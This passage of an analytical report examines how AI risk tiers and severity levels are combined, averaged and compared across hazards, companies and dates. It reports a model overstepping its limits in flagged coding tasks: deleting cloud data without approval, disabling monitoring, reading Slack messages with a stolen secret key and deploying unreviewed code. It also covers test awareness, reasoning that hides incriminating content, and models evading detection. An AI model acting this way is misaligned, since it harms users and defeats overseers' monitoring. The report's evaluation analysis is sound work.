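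Some AI tiers combine capabilities instead of likelihood and severity. OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers, for example, leave open where to place uneven models such as these two:

| Model | Long, complex tasks | Deception and evasion |
|---|---|---|
| P | Tier 2: roughly matches an expert | Tier 1: deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations |
| Q | Tier 1: falls short of an expert | Tier 2: reliably evades several methods of detection |

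Models P and Q are both in Tier 1 if a model has to meet every part of a tier's description, and both in Tier 2 if meeting one part is enough. Neither rule shows which model is more dangerous. The two models' ratings don't show it either, because each model is higher on one of them. Mathematicians call this a partial order, meaning that some pairs can be ranked and others can't.

The right rule for combining capabilities into one tier depends on how the harm would happen. If a model could escape human control only by carrying out a long plan without anyone noticing, its weaker skill limits the danger, so it makes sense to require both skills for a higher tier. That argument fails if something else can supply the missing skill, such as a person who does the planning for the model. If either skill is dangerous by itself, one should be enough for the higher tier.

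OpenAI states that a model reaches the top tier in cybersecurity or CBRN if it meets either of two conditions. Tier 3 for CBRN therefore doesn't show whether a model can help experts create new threats, make biological threats without human intervention, or do both. The two abilities call for different safeguards. Checking who uses the model might help with the first, while the risk from the second depends more on which tools and laboratory equipment the model can control.

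Even the order of the tiers may be a choice rather than a finding. Suppose one model helps experts design new pathogens but explains things too badly to help beginners. Another is excellent at teaching beginners to make a known pathogen but cannot help experts. OpenAI's definitions put the first in Tier 3 and the second in Tier 2. Whether the first is more dangerous depends on how many experts and beginners would misuse the models, and how much harm each could do.

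Engineers have been building scales like this for decades. Krisper describes a 10-point severity scale, used to analyse how products fail, that runs from annoyances through the loss of secondary and then primary functions to safety failures. Ranking a minor safety failure above a complete loss of the product's main function may be sensible, but someone had to decide on that order because it can't be found by measuring severity.

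The problem grows with the number of capabilities. If two models' rankings on each capability were unrelated, the chance that either model was ahead on every capability would be 50% with two capabilities, 25% with three and 12.5% with four. In practice, capabilities tend to improve together, so more pairs will have a clear order than these figures suggest.

### Separate ratings, the worst dimension and written profiles

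A developer can avoid forcing models into a single ranking by publishing a separate rating for each capability. P would be rated "autonomy 2, evasion 1" and Q "autonomy 1, evasion 2". Readers can see where the models differ and still tell when one is rated at least as high as another on every capability. The drawback is that readers don't get a single answer about which model is worse, although for pairs like P and Q any such answer would have been arbitrary.

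The worst-dimension rule uses only the highest rating. NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* applies it to a model's intended use, capabilities and autonomy, each rated from 1 to 5. A model built for entertainment gets a 1 for intended use, but if it has a wide variety of undefined capabilities, it gets a 5 for capabilities and a 5 overall. Low ratings therefore can't offset a high one, as they can in a sum or an average. Changing the numbers assigned to the levels also doesn't change how models rank overall, provided the levels stay in the same order and every dimension uses the same new numbers.

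A developer that combines several ratings into one tier has to assume that a 3 for intended use means the same as a 3 for autonomy, and the combined tier doesn't show how many of the ratings are high. The same is true of ranking models by their worst domain.

A written profile can include details that the ratings leave out, such as "evades monitors only when it has seen how they work". These details help people choose safeguards. But a profile is a poor trigger for a commitment, because two readers may disagree about whether it describes a model that needs stronger security.

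| Method | What the developer must assume | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | Nothing about how the capabilities compare | A single overall ranking |
| Worst dimension | Equal levels match across dimensions | All ratings below the highest |
| Sum or product | The gaps within each scale and the weights between scales | Which dimension produced the score |
| Written profile | Readers will interpret it similarly | Quick comparison and a clear trigger |

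Separate ratings seem the best starting point for deployment decisions, with a short profile to explain unusual combinations. The developer can then decide what each combination requires. It might limit unsupervised running time for P, require stronger monitoring for Q, and delay public release of a model rated Tier 2 on both until the developer has tested both protections.

This is still a matrix, but its cells contain safeguards instead of scores, so it requires no multiplication. The developer should apply Taggart and Wilke's requirement here too, so that a higher rating never leads to weaker protection. Three tiers for each of three capabilities make 27 combinations. If that is too many to manage, the developer can group combinations that need the same safeguards, as long as it doesn't present the groups as a measurement of harm.

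## Can tiers be averaged, and what can replace the average?

To compare two AI systems, evaluators often run each on many tasks and assign every run a severity tier. They usually then average each system's tiers, but the result depends on the sizes of the gaps between tiers, which an ordinal scale doesn't specify.

Suppose evaluators test two systems on ten cases each. All ten of System X's cases are in Tier 2. Nine of System Y's cases are in Tier 1 and one is in Tier 4.

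| Codes for Tiers 1 to 4 | Average for X | Average for Y | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps: 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 | X |
| Tenfold steps: 1, 10, 100, 1000 | 10 | 100.9 | Y |

The arithmetic is right in both rows. X has ten cases in Tier 2, while Y has nine in Tier 1 and one in Tier 4. Y therefore has the higher average whenever the gap between Tiers 1 and 4 is more than ten times the gap between Tiers 1 and 2. It is 3 times as large with equal steps and 111 times as large with tenfold steps. If each step multiplies the code by the same factor, Y has the higher average when that factor is above about 2.5.

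An evaluator who reports averages of 2.0 and 1.3 and concludes that X is worse has therefore assumed that the larger gap is less than ten times the smaller one. That assumption may be reasonable if the tiers describe spelling mistakes, but probably not if Tier 2 is a nuisance and Tier 4 is a destroyed database. Testing more cases doesn't help, because ten thousand cases in the same proportions would give the same two averages.

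### Medians, maximums and ranks

The median is the tier of the middle case when the cases are in order. It is 2 for X and 1 for Y, and recoding can't reverse this because the same cases stay in the middle. (With an even number of cases, the two middle ones may be in different tiers. Reporting "2.5" would then bring the gaps back in.)

But the median misses Y's severe case. Y's median would still be 1 if four of its ten cases were in Tier 4. The median describes a typical case, while safety decisions often depend on rare ones.

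The highest tier observed is 2 for X and 4 for Y, so it does reflect the severe case. But it tends to rise with the amount of testing, so a developer that tested less would tend to look safer. If each run of Y has a 10% chance of reaching Tier 4, the chance of seeing at least one Tier 4 result is 65% in ten runs and more than 99% in fifty.

Another method takes one case at random from each system and asks which is in the higher tier. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test uses comparisons of this kind. X's case is higher in 90% of pairs, so this method misses the severe case too. It can also fail to produce any ranking. Consider three systems on a five-tier scale:

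- All of A's cases are in Tier 3.
- 60% of B's cases are in Tier 2 and 40% are in Tier 5.
- 40% of C's cases are in Tier 1 and 60% are in Tier 4.

A's case has a higher tier than B's in 60% of pairs, B's has a higher tier than C's in 64%, and C's has a higher tier than A's in 60%. Each system is therefore worse than one of the others and better than the remaining one.

Some rank-based tests also rely on the gaps between tiers. Syiem and Velloso point out that the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is used for paired scores, subtracts the scores in each pair before ranking the differences. Suppose a new model moves one task from Tier 1 to Tier 3 and another from Tier 4 to Tier 3. If the tiers are scored 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first change is larger, at 2 against 1. If they are scored 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the second is larger, at 900 against 99. Syiem and Velloso counted 61 uses of this test on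 ordinal data in their sample of papers.

### Exceedance shares and dominance

The exceedance share at a tier is the fraction of cases at or above it.

| System | Tier 2 or above | Tier 3 or above | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Y | 10% | 10% | 10% |

These shares don't change when someone recodes the tiers. They show that X more often reaches Tier 2 and Y more often reaches Tiers 3 and 4, which no single average or median can show.

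They also explain when an average is safe. Let *c₁* to *c₄* be the codes for the four tiers, and let *S₂*, *S₃* and *S₄* be the exceedance shares. The code for a Tier 3 case is *c₁*, plus the gap from Tier 1 to Tier 2, plus the gap from Tier 2 to Tier 3. Every case therefore contributes *c₁* to the average, but only the cases at or above a tier contribute the gap just below it. This gives

average = *c₁* + (*c₂* − *c₁*)*S₂* + (*c₃* − *c₂*)*S₃* + (*c₄* − *c₃*)*S₄*.

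For Y with tenfold steps, that is 1 + 9 × 0.1 + 90 × 0.1 + 900 × 0.1 = 100.9.

Now subtract the average for one system, A, from the average for another, B. The *c₁* terms cancel, leaving each gap multiplied by the difference between the two shares at that tier:

difference = (*c₂* − *c₁*)(*S₂*ᴮ − *S₂*ᴬ) + (*c₃* − *c₂*)(*S₃*ᴮ − *S₃*ᴬ) + (*c₄* − *c₃*)(*S₄*ᴮ − *S₄*ᴬ).

Any coding that preserves the order of the tiers has a positive gap between each tier and the next. If B's share at or above each tier is at least as high as A's, and higher for at least one tier, then B's average minus A's has no negative terms and at least one positive term. B therefore has the higher average whatever the sizes of the gaps. This is called dominance, or stochastic dominance in statistics.

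If the shares cross, so that B is ahead at one tier and A at another, the ranking depends on the coding. Making the gap large enough at a tier where either system is ahead gives that system the higher average. So we can tell from the tier counts alone which system has the higher average only if one dominates the other.

For example, suppose two systems, P and Q, have these results.

| System | Cases in Tiers 1, 2, 3, 4 | Tier 2 or above | Tier 3 or above | Tier 4 | Average, equal steps | Average, tenfold steps |
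|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5, 3, 2, 0 | 50% | 20% | 0% | 1.7 | 23.5 |
| Q | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.0 | 123.4 |

Q is worse under any coding because its share is higher at every tier. How much worse is unknown, because the averages differ by 0.3 under one coding and by 99.9 under the other.

P and Q also differ by only one case, which could easily be luck. P had no Tier 4 results in ten runs, which gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 26% on its true Tier 4 rate. Dominance in a small sample is therefore weak evidence of dominance in later use.

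In *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) test for dominance by comparing how well four models predict the observed counts. In these models, the two groups are the same, one is shifted by a constant amount, one dominates the other, or their relationship is unrestricted. They recommend checking for dominance before comparing averages or medians, because dominance determines the order of both, while the order of either doesn't establish dominance.

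### When the shares cross

Schnuerch and colleagues illustrate crossing shares with invented answers from 100 Marines and 100 college students, who say how often they feel sad.

| Group | Never | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marines | 40 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Students | 5 | 12 | 19 | 44 | 20 |

With the answers numbered 1 to 5, the average is 2.75 for the Marines and 3.62 for the students. The median answer is "rarely" for the Marines and "often" for the students. Both summaries make the students look sadder, but more Marines than students are always sad. If each answer is instead given ten times the value of the one below it, the Marines have the higher average, about 3,107 against 2,460. Anyone deciding where to send a counsellor would want to see the whole table.

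Crossing sometimes happens because the data mix different groups. In a survey of over 11,000 Americans that Schnuerch and colleagues reanalysed, 24% rated President Trump's response to Covid-19 excellent and 32% rated it poor. The figures for state officials were 21% and 8%, so Trump had more ratings at both extremes. When the researchers separated the respondents by party, the crossing disappeared. Republicans rated Trump higher than they rated state officials, and Democrats rated him lower.

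AI evaluators could try the same thing, for instance by separating coding tasks from web browsing. If one model is worse at coding and the other at browsing, a developer can restrict each model where it does badly. A single decision about both kinds of task would still require weighing coding against browsing.

Some crossings can be settled by knowing only a little about the gaps between tiers. Suppose everyone agrees that each step up is at least as large as the step below it. Then five cases in Tier 1 and five in Tier 3 are at least as bad on average as ten cases in Tier 2, because moving a case from Tier 2 up to Tier 3 adds at least as much as moving another down to Tier 1 removes. This assumption doesn't settle X against Y, since equal steps and tenfold steps both satisfy it.

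In that case, the evaluator can report the break-even point: "Y is worse if the gap from Tier 1 to Tier 4 is more than ten times the gap from Tier 1 to Tier 2." Readers can then argue about whether the first gap is that large, which is much harder when the assumption is hidden in an average.

### False alarms, missed effects and reversals

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, examined articles in three psychology journals that mentioned Likert ratings, which run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Every article that analysed ordinal data (68 in total, according to the tutorial *Ordinal Models*) used a metric model, which treats the category numbers as measurements.

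Liddell and Kruschke show that comparing groups by their average ordinal ratings can produce a difference that doesn't exist, miss one that does, or put two groups in the wrong order. These errors occur because an average rating depends on the spread of the underlying values as well as their mean.

The same thing can happen with tiers. Suppose the harm in each system's cases below follows a bell curve on some underlying scale, and cut points at 0, 1 and 2 divide that scale into four tiers. The evaluators number the tiers 1 to 4 and average them over a very large number of cases.

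| System | True mean | Standard deviation | Average tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.84 |
| K | 2.5 | 2 | 3.27 |
| L | 3.0 | 2 | 3.47 |
| M | 4.5 | 2 | 3.84 |

J and K have the same true mean, but J's average tier is higher, which is a false alarm. J and M have the same average tier despite very different true means, which is a missed effect. L has a higher true mean than J but a lower average tier, which is a reversal.

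The errors occur even though the cut points are evenly spaced, because some tiers are open-ended. A case at 2.1 and a case at 9 both count as 4, so L's most harmful cases add no more to its average than cases just over the cut point, while its milder cases still pull the average down.

The example also shows a limit of dominance. J has a higher exceedance share than L at every tier (84% against 69% in Tier 4, for instance), yet L has the higher true mean. This is possible because the dominance proof assigns every case in a tier the same code. If the codes represent harm, the proof holds only when the average harm within each tier is the same for both systems. Dominance shows which system has the worse tiers under any coding, but a claim about expected harm also requires evidence about the cases inside each tier.

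Liddell and Kruschke also found that averaging several ordinal ratings doesn't solve these problems, and that a metric analysis can't reliably detect them. They recommend models that estimate where the cut points lie on an underlying scale. Their survey shows that the 68 articles used a method that can produce errors, but not that the articles' conclusions were wrong.

### Averages from AI judges

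AI evaluators now average ordinal scores on a large scale, because they often use one language model to grade another's answers. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) write that public leaderboards routinely treat these grades as if the steps between them were equal. They cite Liddell and Kruschke for the claim that this produces systematic reversals, which is slightly too strong because reversals are possible but not inevitable. More convincingly, they say that more data can't correct the error, because it only narrows the uncertainty around a biased estimate.

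Some results look more reassuring. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to grade eight models on two benchmarks with several numerical ranges, including 0–5, 0–100 and 0.3–0.7. It converted the grades to a common 0–100 scale and averaged them. Changing the range from 0–5 to 0–10 lowered the average by 3.4 points on one benchmark, but the order of the eight models never changed.

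This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on which range the judge uses, but much weaker evidence that it would hold if the gaps were unequal. Converting every range to 0–100 stretches or shifts the whole scale, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, without changing the relative sizes of the gaps. A better test would make the top gap a hundred times as large as the bottom one and check whether the ranking stayed the same.

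A judge can also rank answers perfectly and still produce the wrong averages. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) proves this for judges whose scores researchers compare with workers' ratings. Within any task, one can multiply the judge's scores by a positive number and add a constant to reach any average one likes, without changing the order of the answers. For example, suppose workers and a judge rate three answers to each of two tasks:

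| Task | Workers' ratings | Judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Coding | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3 |

The judge orders the answers correctly within each task but wrongly concludes that the legal answers are better than the coding answers. Exceedance shares don't fix this. If a score of 4 or more counts as acceptable, the workers accept none of the three legal answers, while the judge accepts two. Using shares removes the assumption about gaps, but the judge still has to put each case in the right tier.

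### When an average is good enough

Many researchers defend averages on practical grounds. Jones (2021) notes that analysts often apply ordinary linear models to ordinal ratings with little loss, particularly when the scale has five or more levels, but he adds that recent work has shown the practice can cause serious errors. Syiem and Velloso say that tests based on ranks are less sensitive than tests based on averages and may miss a real effect.

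The possibility of a reversal may not be much of an objection by itself. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) cites earlier work showing that some order-preserving recoding can reverse virtually any finding based on Likert scales. To assess how easily a finding reverses, its method searches for the recoding closest to equal steps that still changes the result. If only a very uneven scale would reverse the finding, the finding is fairly safe.

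The same check works for tiers. Take two systems with 100 cases each:

| System | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Average, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 10 | 30 | 60 | 0 | 2.50 |
| T | 50 | 30 | 19 | 1 | 1.71 |

The shares for R and T cross because T has the only Tier 4 case. T has the higher average only if the gap from Tier 3 to Tier 4 is more than 40 times the gap from Tier 1 to Tier 3. If each step multiplies the code by the same factor, that factor must exceed about 41, compared with 2.5 for X and Y. R's higher average is therefore much more robust to the choice of codes than X's.

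An average is a reasonable guide to which system is worse if one system dominates the other, or if reversing the result would require gaps between tiers that nobody would accept. To draw conclusions about underlying harm, the evaluator also needs the two systems to have similar spreads and few cases in an open-ended tier. Even then, the average supports a ranking rather than a claim such as "30% worse".

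These conditions are easier to meet in a satisfaction survey than in a safety evaluation. A catastrophic failure can easily be a thousand times worse than a minor one, while the difference between "satisfied" and "very satisfied" is unlikely to be that large. Evaluators also see so few catastrophic failures that the upper tiers are nearly empty.

### OpenAI's severity flags

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it reported severity levels for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra received "roughly half as many flags" for higher-severity misaligned behaviour in a simulation using more than 54,000 coding tasks.

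The tasks came from OpenAI employees' past use of the company's coding agent, Codex. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation fixed and had each model produce a new final turn. Another language model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then gave the final turn a severity level from 0 to 4.

| Level | Meaning | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Lower severity, such as overstating confidence | 13.62% of tasks | 19.46% of tasks |
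| 3 | Behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to | 34 flags (0.063%) | 73 flags (0.135%) |
| 4 | Behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's examples for level 3 include deleting cloud data without approval, disabling monitoring and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services.

Counting the flags at level 3 or above is legitimate because the count depends on only one cut point. Astra had 53% fewer of these flags, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the flags are independent, a 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%.

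The published figures don't quite establish dominance, because OpenAI combines levels 1 and 2 and so doesn't report the share at level 2 or above. Astra has the lower share at level 1 or above (about 13.7% against 19.6%) and at level 3 or above, and the models tie at level 4. But if most of Astra's flags in the combined group were at level 2 and most of Sol's were at level 1, Astra could have the higher share at level 2 or above. There is no particular reason to expect this, and OpenAI could settle the question by publishing that share for both models.

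A model with half as many flags as another need not do half as much harm, partly because level 3 covers very different actions. In one of Astra's flagged cases, the model took a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a script so that it could deploy unreviewed code. Suppose each of Sol's 73 flagged actions would cost $1,000, for a total of $73,000. If 33 of Astra's 34 would also cost $1,000 each and the last would destroy data worth $100,000, Astra's total would be $133,000, nearly twice Sol's, from fewer than half as many flags.

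The lower levels matter too. The percentages work out to about 7,400 lower-severity flags for Astra and 10,600 for Sol. Suppose every flag at level 1 or 2 does one unit of harm, level 0 does none, and a level 3 flag does the same amount of harm whichever model causes it.

| Harm of a level 3 flag | Astra's total | Sol's total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 7,400 | 10,600 | 30% |
| 10 units | 7,700 | 11,300 | 32% |
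| 100 units | 10,800 | 17,900 | 40% |
| 1,000 units | 41,400 | 83,600 | 50% |

The reduction in total harm approaches 53% only when level 3 is so much worse than the other levels that their flags add almost nothing to the total. Under these assumptions, the reduction is always at least 30%, which is more useful to know than any average severity. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions, especially the one that treats levels 1 and 2 as equal.

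Level 4 cases could still matter even though none were flagged. With no cases in 54,218 independent tasks, the one-sided 95% upper bound on their rate is about 1 in 18,000. At that rate, a company that ran a million similar tasks could see around 55 level 4 cases. Since level 4 is the worst category, even a few could outweigh the difference at level 3.

Small counts also make it hard to rank the newer models against each other. On a separate set of 50,319 tasks, GPT-6 Sol had 42 flags at level 3 or above, 36% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 66. Astra's reduction was larger, at 53%, but with so few flags, chance could easily produce the difference between GPT-6 Sol's rate of 0.083% and Astra's 0.063%.

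The larger doubt is whether the monitor detects misbehaviour equally well in both models. It judged misalignment from each model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's. Astra also showed signs of knowing it was being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags, so test awareness probably doesn't explain the result. Poorer detection is harder to rule out. To explain the whole difference, the monitor would have to detect Astra's level 3 actions less than half as often as Sol's.

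## Does the same tier mean the same thing across hazards, companies and dates?

Comparing how often two systems reach Tier 3 makes sense only if Tier 3 has the same definition for both. OpenAI's severity counts for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol met this condition because one monitor applied the same set of levels to both models. Many comparisons don't meet it, such as those between High in biology and High in cybersecurity, between one company's rating and another's, or between this year's label and last year's.

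### High in biology and High in cybersecurity

In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, High in biology and High in cybersecurity may not be equally dangerous. The framework has one definition of severe harm for all its categories, but that definition only sets the size of harm that concerns the company. OpenAI doesn't state how much more likely a High model makes such harm.

The same tier can also describe help for different people. In OpenAI's governance framework, Tier 2 concerns help for novices with biological and chemical threats, but help for small organisations with cybersecurity threats.

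Anyone who claims that two tiers carry similar harm needs at least three estimates for each hazard: how many people will attempt an attack, how much the model raises their chance of success, and how much harm a successful attack causes.

| Hazard | Attempts per year | Added chance of success | Harm per success | Added expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 10,000 | 5 percentage points | $2 million | $1 billion |
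| Biology, first estimate | 2 | 1 percentage point | $500 billion | $10 billion |
| Biology, second estimate | 2 | 0.05 percentage points | $500 billion | $0.5 billion |

The biological risk is ten times the cyber risk on one estimate and half the cyber risk on the other. People attempt biological attacks so rarely that past cases would give little evidence about which estimate is more accurate.

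The table also measures all harm in dollars, although a biological attack mainly kills people and a cyberattack mainly costs money. Some companies' definitions of severe harm imply an exchange rate between deaths and dollars. OpenAI's governance framework lists 50 deaths alongside $1 billion, which implies $20 million per death if the two are equally serious. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI, which develops the Grok models, lists 100 deaths alongside $1 billion, or $10 million per death on the same assumption. A developer that wanted High to mean the same amount of harm across hazards would have to state and defend such a rate.

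Anthropic also uses one word for different hazards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates both the risk from automated AI research and the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The shared word doesn't establish that the two risks are equal.

This doesn't matter as long as each tier only triggers safeguards for its own hazard, but it does matter when someone counts a model's "High" ratings.

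### Two companies' thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI and Anthropic each have one threshold for known weapons and another for new ones. The rows for Anthropic use the short definitions in its September 2026 system card.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Baseline | Help required |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Someone with a basic technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" help that enables them to create a known threat |
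| Anthropic, CB-1 | Someone with a basic technical background | None in the short definition | Could "meaningfully help" them synthesise a known weapon |
| OpenAI, Tier 3 | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | None in the definition | Enables a highly dangerous new threat, or completes a biological threat without human intervention |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | People who lack rare expert talent | None in the short definition | Functionally replaces that talent, which limits the development of new weapons |

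The two lower thresholds are similar in that both concern people with basic training and depend on the word "meaningful". OpenAI's wording seems somewhat more demanding, because a model could help someone with synthesis without enabling them to create a working weapon. Neither company quantifies "meaningful", so it could mean raising a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2% or from 1% to 20%.

The upper thresholds differ more. Suppose a model helps experienced virologists design a dangerous pathogen that they could not have designed alone, but makes mistakes that only a virologist would notice. The model meets OpenAI's definition because it enables an expert, but not Anthropic's, because it can't replace one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 keeps the model below CB-2 partly because its failures limit how well it can substitute for scarce expertise, which is a stronger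 reason under Anthropic's definition than under OpenAI's.

Safeguards have little effect on either company's capability tiers, because OpenAI tests versions that almost never refuse, and Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards.

Comparing a capability tier with a risk rating is a worse mistake. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, while Anthropic rates the risk from Mythos 5.1's work on AI research as low. These ratings don't show that OpenAI's model is more dangerous, because OpenAI's label describes what a model can do rather than how much risk it poses.

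The companies also look for different increases in speed. OpenAI's Critical level can require progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. Anthropic reports that it has measured no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it can attribute to AI. A company whose research had tripled in speed would have passed Anthropic's figure but not OpenAI's.

### How SaferAI graded twelve frameworks

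These differences would matter less if each company explained how its thresholds relate to harm. Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, looked for such explanations in the frameworks of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

Researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores run from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard, with steps at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. One researcher scored most of the criteria first, another scored those on governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. The final grade is a weighted average of these scores. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

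The companies did especially badly on the parts that would make tiers comparable:

- Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for quantitative risk thresholds. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them.
- None stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity.
- Meta scored highest on risk modelling, with 41%, followed by xAI with 31%. Both described concrete routes from an AI model to a catastrophe, but no company published the probability or severity of such routes.
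- None scored above 50% for showing that its thresholds and safeguards together keep risk below an acceptable level.

The study is limited because the researchers graded documents rather than conduct, and gave credit for having a threshold even if it was too high to be useful. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's grade is for a May 2025 policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

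The grades are themselves ordinal categories turned into numbers. A framework that scores 0%, 0% and 75% on three equally weighted criteria averages 25%, and one that scores 10%, 25% and 25% averages 20%. Numbering the seven levels from 0 to 6 instead would make the averages 1.3 and 1.7, putting the second framework ahead. Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI is therefore too small to mean much. The finding that eight companies scored 10% or less doesn't depend on the numbering.

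### OpenAI's levels since 2023

A company's own labels can change meaning as well. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI scored models before and after safeguards. It would deploy a model only if the score after safeguards was Medium or below, and would continue developing the model only if that score was High or below.

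The 2025 version kept only the High and Critical tiers, which rate a model before safeguards. It allows the release of a High model if the safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI may now release some models it would once have held back, but the labels don't show this. If a model scores High before safeguards and Medium after them, OpenAI could have released it as Medium under the 2023 rules and can release it as High under the 2025 rules. The clearer change is to the standard for safeguards, which had to bring the model down to a named level in 2023 and now have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

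OpenAI also moved some of the cut points. In 2023, a model was Critical if it would let anyone create a known biological threat. The 2025 definition of Critical leaves this out, so the same model could now be rated only High.

Other companies have changed their definitions while keeping the label. Google DeepMind replaced two Critical Capability Levels for cybersecurity, which had numerical benchmarks, with one that is defined less precisely. xAI removed specific capability thresholds altogether. According to the SaferAI researchers, Grok 4 had exceeded the cybersecurity thresholds in xAI's draft framework in July 2025, and xAI published the final version without them in August.

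Companies may have good reasons for such changes, since an early threshold can turn out to measure the wrong thing. The researchers complain that outsiders can't tell a correction from a retreat when a company publishes no explanation. They contrast such companies with Anthropic, which explained at length why it had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

### Fixed and moving baselines

A tier's meaning can change over time even if its wording stays the same. "More help than existing tools" is a harder standard to meet in 2026 than in 2021 because the existing tools are better.

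Suppose 10% of novices can complete a laboratory task with the tools of 2021, and five successive models raise this to 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 35%. A developer rates a model High if it adds at least 20 percentage points. The fourth and fifth models are High if the developer measures them against the 2021 tools. If it compares each model with the best earlier one instead, none is High, because each adds only five points, even though novices are now three and a half times as likely to succeed as they were with the 2021 tools.

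One company's release can lower another model's rating under Google DeepMind's rule, which compares models with "widely available" ones, and under Meta's, which applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. OpenAI's 2021 baseline prevents this for known biological and chemical threats.

A moving baseline is better for estimating what a particular release adds. If attackers can already download an equally capable model for free, releasing another may add little risk, but a fixed baseline would still rate the new model High. The fixed baseline is better for tracking how much help attackers can get, so a developer could report both.

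OpenAI's tiers for CBRN threats use two different baselines. Tier 1 covers models with minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", while Tier 2 is defined by comparison with the tools of 2021. Public information has improved since then, so a model could fit both tiers if it added almost nothing to what is public now but still gave novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021.

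Google DeepMind's revision also replaced a fixed baseline with a vaguer one. Its threshold for automated AI research once referred to a substantial speedup in progress, such as a doubling, compared with 2020–2024. The newer wording refers to "historical rates", so an evaluator in 2027 could choose a period when AI was already speeding up research and find less acceleration.

### Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low"

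On 24 July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relied on an earlier assessment that Claude Fable 5 posed "very low" alignment risk, and reported no new concerning properties in Opus 5. Two months later, the card for Opus 5.5 described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low".

This doesn't show that Opus 5.5 is riskier than Opus 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, changed the company's overall assessment between the two cards. The card for Opus 5.5 says the rating "remains" low. Anthropic attributes the change in its assessment to greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) gives the same reason.

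Uncertainty alone can raise a risk estimate. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if a company's controls work as it believes, and 1 in 100 if they don't. If the company's confidence in the controls falls from 99.9% to 95%, the overall chance rises from about 1 in 9,100 to about 1 in 1,700, even though the models haven't changed.

Risk had also risen earlier without a change of label. Anthropic called the risk "very low but not negligible" in a report on Claude Opus 4.6, and very low but higher than before for a later model. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 again called the risk "very low", though higher than for previous Sonnet models. These increases happened within one label, and a reader can't tell whether the step to "low" was larger than any of them.

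The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the rating for automated AI research stayed at "low", but that Anthropic was noticeably less confident in it because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between models.

An old rating may also have left out facts that were unknown at the time. According to the Russian-language article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), Anthropic found in April that its bioweapons filters had not been working on its platforms for collecting human feedback since May 2025. The gap covered 133 million conversations with about 50,000 contractors. Anthropic found no clear malicious use, but its February risk report had not considered these platforms. Comparing the February and August ratings at face value would suggest that the risk rose when Anthropic learned of the gap, although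 the gap already existed in February.

The same article reports that Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel weapons from models that significantly help attackers to models that functionally replace scarce expertise. A model that significantly helped attackers without replacing scarce expertise could be above the old threshold and below the new one.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers could test the argument for "low", but they couldn't independently check the evidence.

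### How people read words for probability

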